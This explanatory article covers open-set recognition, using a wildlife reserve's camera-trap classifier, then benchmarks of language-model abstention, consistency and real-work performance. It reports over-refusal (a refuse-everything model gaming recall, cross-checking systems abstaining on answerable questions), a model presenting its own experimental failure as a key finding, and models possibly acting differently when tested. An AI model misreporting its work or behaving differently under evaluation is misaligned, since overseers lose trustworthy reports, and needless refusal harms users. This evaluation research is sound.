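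A second model can help estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data if it doesn't share the classifier's biases. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the classifier's predictions with those of a general-purpose model and measures how well the classifier agrees with the result. But as *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) points out, the problem has no definite answer if the new data can differ from the old in any way. Every estimator must therefore assume something about how the data changed. Labelling 200 random photos from the new data avoids such assumptions and, at an accuracy of 85%, gives a margin of error of about 5 points.

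### What happens to rejected photos

Suppose the reserve's cameras take 50,000 photos a month and 5% show unknown species. The system rejects 10% of the photos of known species and 70% of the photos of unknown species, which comes to 4,750 + 1,750, or 6,500 photos. At ten seconds each, a ranger needs about 18 hours a month to review them. If snow raised the rejection rate for known species to 30%, the ranger would have 16,000 photos to review, which would take about 44 hours.

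The overall rejection rate is also a useful warning signal that takes no extra work to track, but a rise can have more than one cause. The rate is normally 13% here. It would rise to 19% if unknown species tripled to 15% of the photos, or if the system began rejecting 16% of known animals instead of 10%. The ranger's labels show which has happened, and therefore whether the model needs classes for new species or more training photos of known animals in snow.

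Labels from rejected photos alone misrepresent the full set of photos, because they leave out the 750 unknown animals that the system accepts each month and the roughly 2,100 known ones that it accepts and mislabels. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) study this problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Their method corrects for selective labels and covariate shift together, and it estimated a model's error on intensive-care records more accurately than methods that corrected for only one.

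The reserve can reduce the problem at the source by also reviewing a random 1% of accepted photos. Reviewing these 435 extra photos would take a little over an hour. About 6.6% of accepted photos have a wrong label, and the reserve could use the sample to estimate that figure to within about 2.3 percentage points.

Once the ranger has labelled enough porcupines, the developers can add an eleventh class and retrain, much as BitMind does with new kinds of deepfake. If porcupines appear in 500 of the month's photos and the system rejects 70% of them, 350 reach the ranger. The other 150 probably look the most like known animals, which makes them the most useful examples for training the new class. A search through the photos labelled "hyena" could recover some of them. Retraining also changes the rejection scores, so the developers must set a new threshold and test it on species other than porcupines,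 because porcupines are now a known class.

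## Open-set conditions for language and vision-language models

Language models and vision-language models write text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and vision-language models also accept pictures. A ranger could show one a photo from the reserve and get the answer "porcupine", though no developer listed porcupine as a class. Developers train these models on vast collections of text and pictures that they often don't disclose, so outsiders can't check what the training covered.

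When a model has no list of classes, an input can be "unknown" in other ways. A question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or leave out something the answer depends on. In these cases the model should abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer. An unfamiliar input, such as an odd view of a common object, also counts as unknown but may still have a correct answer.

### What carries over from classifiers

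Openness requires a count of training classes, and semantic shift requires knowing which classes were absent, so neither applies directly to language and vision-language models. Measuring how unusual an input is also helps less, because an unanswerable question can look ordinary. For example, "Each lion eats 7 kg of meat a day. How much do the reserve's lions eat in a week?" resembles many school problems, but it doesn't give the number of lions.

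The trade-off between wrong answers and rejections does carry over. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If a model's answer is right with probability p, then

expected score from answering = p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 67% for λ = 2. The result is a version of Chow's rule that needs no list of classes.

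*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies this scoring to published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, so with λ = 1 it scored −22.6. Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right but scored higher, at −14.5, because it attempted only a quarter of the questions. All eight models scored below zero, which is the score a program would get by never answering.

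### How AbstentionBench measures abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions in total, including some that models should answer. It groups the reasons for abstaining into six kinds, shown here with examples from the reserve.

| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many lions will live here in 2100? |
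| The premise is false | How far can a porcupine shoot its quills? |
| The answer may have changed since training | How many rhinos does the reserve have today? |
| The answer is subjective | Which antelope is the most beautiful? |
| The context lacks a detail | This buffalo needs 5 mg of a drug per kg. What dose is that? |
| The intent is unclear | How long are they? |

A model can abstain by saying "I don't know", by correcting a false premise, such as the idea that porcupines can shoot their quills, or by giving a partial answer with suitable caveats. This variety makes abstention hard to detect automatically, so the researchers used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each response abstained. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample.

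The judge's errors can make a real difference look smaller. If it misjudged 12% of abstentions and 12% of other responses, a fall in abstention from 60% to 45% would be measured as a fall from 58% to 46%. The judge's instructions, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces, tell it whether abstention was the right response. That could bias its verdicts towards the right response and make models look better than they are.

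The two main measures are

abstention recall = correct abstentions / questions that call for abstention

abstention precision = correct abstentions / all abstentions

Suppose a test has 40 unanswerable questions and 60 answerable ones.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 24 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 60% | 80% |
| Refuses everything | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 40% |

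The model that refuses everything gets perfect recall without distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its precision reveals the problem in this example, but if 90 of the 100 questions were unanswerable, the same model would have a precision of 90%. Reporting results separately for answerable and unanswerable questions avoids this problem, much as a risk-coverage curve reports coverage alongside risk.

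*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests vision-language models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. A model that refuses every question scores 100% on the unanswerable ones and 0% on the answerable ones. With ordinary instructions, the three models tested almost never abstained. Systems that used Claude models to check one another's answers handled 75% to 92% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset correctly, but only 36% to 40% of the answerable ones, compared with 61% for a baseline that never abstained.

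### Reasoning training and the models of 2025

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several intermediate versions of open models. They focused on recall because precision was generally high. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

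Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 than in the ordinary models from which developers had made them, and it was lower even on mathematics and science questions. The added reasoning training is the likely cause, because each pair shared its design and original training. The figure comes from only two pairs of models, all now old.

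Other evidence from the same study suggests that the way developers reward reasoning may worsen abstention. Tülu 3, an open model, has released versions from successive stages of training, and abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. For o1, the results were mixed.

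### Results for newer models

*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning cut the model's correct abstentions on unanswerable questions from 45% to 7% when it had no documents to consult, and from 88% to 74% when it could search for documents once.

Reasoning also made the model attempt more of the answerable questions. With documents, its attempts rose from 79% to 96% and its accuracy from 57% to 70%. Much of the change therefore seems to come from a greater tendency to answer any question, rather than a worse ability to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The newer Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on only 4% of unanswerable questions without documents but 71% with them, while still attempting 95% of the answerable ones.

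*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. Both versions let the model abstain.

When the right answer was present, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the three Claude models between 36% and 49%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

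ChatGPT Astra shows why recall can mislead. It abstained on 74% of the questions with no right answer, but also on 63% of those that had one. Many of those abstentions may still have been sensible, because each question concerns a finding from a single paper, and a model that hasn't learned the finding can't tell whether the right answer is missing. Its overall scores imply that when it did answer a question with a valid option, it was right about nine times in ten.

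Papers also define recall differently, so their scores may not be directly comparable. AbstentionBench uses the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Wilcox and colleagues also include answerable questions the model gets wrong in the denominator. If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and gets 20 answerable ones wrong, its recall is 60% by AbstentionBench's definition but 60 / (60 + 40 + 20), or 50%, by theirs.

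### Training a model to abstain

A model may answer a flawed question even when it can recognise the flaw. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this in reasoning models given problems such as mathematics questions with missing conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Liu and colleagues raised the abstention rate by monitoring the model for signs that it had recognised a flaw and intervening as it answered. In such cases, getting the model to act on the flaws it recognises matters more than improving its ability to detect them.

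Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried to supply that reason through training. They first trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small language model, on examples of abstention that explained what was missing. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. About 30% of the questions in this stage were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

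| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

The penalty of −1 raises how sure the model should be that a question is unanswerable before it abstains. Suppose the model would solve 60% of answerable questions and correctly explain 80% of the flaws in unanswerable ones. Abstaining on an unanswerable question then earns 0.86 on average, and the model gains by abstaining when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 65%. Without the penalty, that threshold would be 41%.

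The results on the researchers' own test fit this calculation.

| Model | Answerable questions right | "I don't know" to answerable | "I don't know" to unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% |

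The original model said "I don't know" twice as often to answerable questions as to unanswerable ones. After training, it said this more often to the unanswerable ones. The trained model, Abstain-R1, also correctly explained the flaw in 55% of the unanswerable questions. It preserved the original model's performance on answerable questions, as Liang and colleagues say, but training without unanswerable questions raised accuracy by another 10 points, so learning to abstain meant giving up some accuracy.

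The gain also depended on how familiar the questions were. The researchers built their test from the same groups of datasets as the training examples. On Abstain-QA, which was not used in training, correct abstention rose only from 30% to 40%. The reward teaches the model to spot flawed questions, but it discourages the model from saying "I don't know" to an answerable question it can't solve, because a wrong answer earns more.

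### Humanity's First Exam

Even on questions with clear answers, a model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 136 families of four prompts. Each family has a simple task, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and three close variants. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt.

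Their strictest measure is the chance that four runs, drawn at random from the six, are all correct for all four prompts:

family score = Π_j C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c_j is the number of correct runs on prompt j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from n. If a model gets three of the four prompts right in all six runs and the fourth right in five, its accuracy on single tries is 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

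The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their family scores averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, at 92%. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The leading models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular prompts, some of which they failed every time.

The researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks. People answered the original prompt in each family correctly 91% of the time, even after the researchers dropped prompts that at least two of four people had missed.

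Mistakes in reading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the prompts had pictures. Common errors included misjudging directions and miscounting objects, and partly hidden objects were a recurring problem. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted the family score only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks, compared with an increase from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

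### Unfamiliar pictures of familiar things

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that new classes are a poor way to test vision-language models, because nobody can establish which classes the training data lacked. They instead look for objects that training probably covered poorly. An object qualifies if it has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form. At the reserve, such an object could be a hyena at the edge of a photo of a truck, or a lion that has lost its mane.

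To find such objects, they start from a measure of how strongly a picture x supports a description c:

PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))]

If "hyena" applies to 1% of all pictures but has a 20% chance of applying to this one, the ratio inside the brackets is 20. The true probabilities are unavailable, so the researchers estimate the measure with picture-and-caption models such as CLIP. They call an object hard if the models agree that it is out of distribution and simple if the models disagree. People then check the selection.

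The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, of which 18,000 are hard. Ten vision-language models did notably worse on the hard items than on ordinary ones, even though the classes were common. In classifier terms, the benchmark mostly measures robustness to covariate shift, since each item has a correct answer and the model shouldn't reject it. The selection also favours items that confuse existing models, so the drop doesn't show how often a model would fail on a random sample of the reserve's photos.

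### Shortcuts from post-training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. This post-training usually combines many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn accidental patterns in these datasets, a form of shortcut learning. For example, if the requests for computer code all use formal language, the model may respond to other formal requests with code.

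When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. The model could do the sum, but something about the question triggered the habit of correcting the user, so making it better at arithmetic would not fix the error.

The researchers built a search tool, SURF, to find such failures. It combines features such as "the query is in Russian" into new prompts, scores the model's responses, and reuses the features that led to the worst ones. The researchers then examined 75 of the resulting prompts for each model and type of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of them, GPT-5.1 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%. These aren't failure rates for ordinary users, because SURF searches for prompts that cause failures. The failures generally persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts.

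Murray and colleagues could trace many of Tülu 3's failures to patterns in particular datasets because its training data are public. They point out that these failures differ from shortcuts in classifiers, since examples of a behaviour rarely show exactly where it should stop, whereas a photo of a buffalo has a correct label whatever the background. Even with accurate training examples, a model may therefore have to guess when to correct a user.

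### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI compared models with its own staff by giving the models tasks from its daily work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements, all of which an employee's work would have to meet.

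A partial score may be worth little. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a response length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person would have to notice the mistake before using any of the results.

A November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Their family scores on Humanity's First Exam are 74% and 92%, respectively. A reserve choosing between them would learn more from a trial on its own work than from the index or the exam.

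Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one organisation, and the selection changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult but makes the average score a poor measure of how much of the job models could take over. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in use harder to predict.

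### Can the gap between training and use explain uneven abilities?

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) attributes the uneven capabilities of frontier models to what roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because a floor is easy to simulate. Hammering is harder to learn because a small error in the simulated forces can lead the robot to learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

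Lee argues that programming and mathematics are like walking in that developers can train models on huge numbers of realistic problems, because a computer can run a program or check a formal proof. But most office work involves other people and the wider world, which nobody can simulate well. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028. Epoch's results fit part of this account, since models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement.

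Humanity's First Exam is harder to reconcile with Lee's argument. Counting overlapping keys involves no other people, and a developer could generate endless pictures with known answers. Models still miscount the keys, so ease of simulation isn't enough to guarantee reliability. Lee could reply that developers have put less effort into these tasks. The family score rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for its successor, so reliability on these tasks can improve quickly, but the scores don't show what caused the improvement.

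Abilities also differ between mathematics and software, the two fields that Lee considers easy to simulate. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by a different Lee, Jaeho Lee, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The software gap is small, and the two companies may have had different training priorities. Ease of simulation may limit how fast a skill can improve, but it doesn't explain why one company's model is better at mathematics and another's at software.
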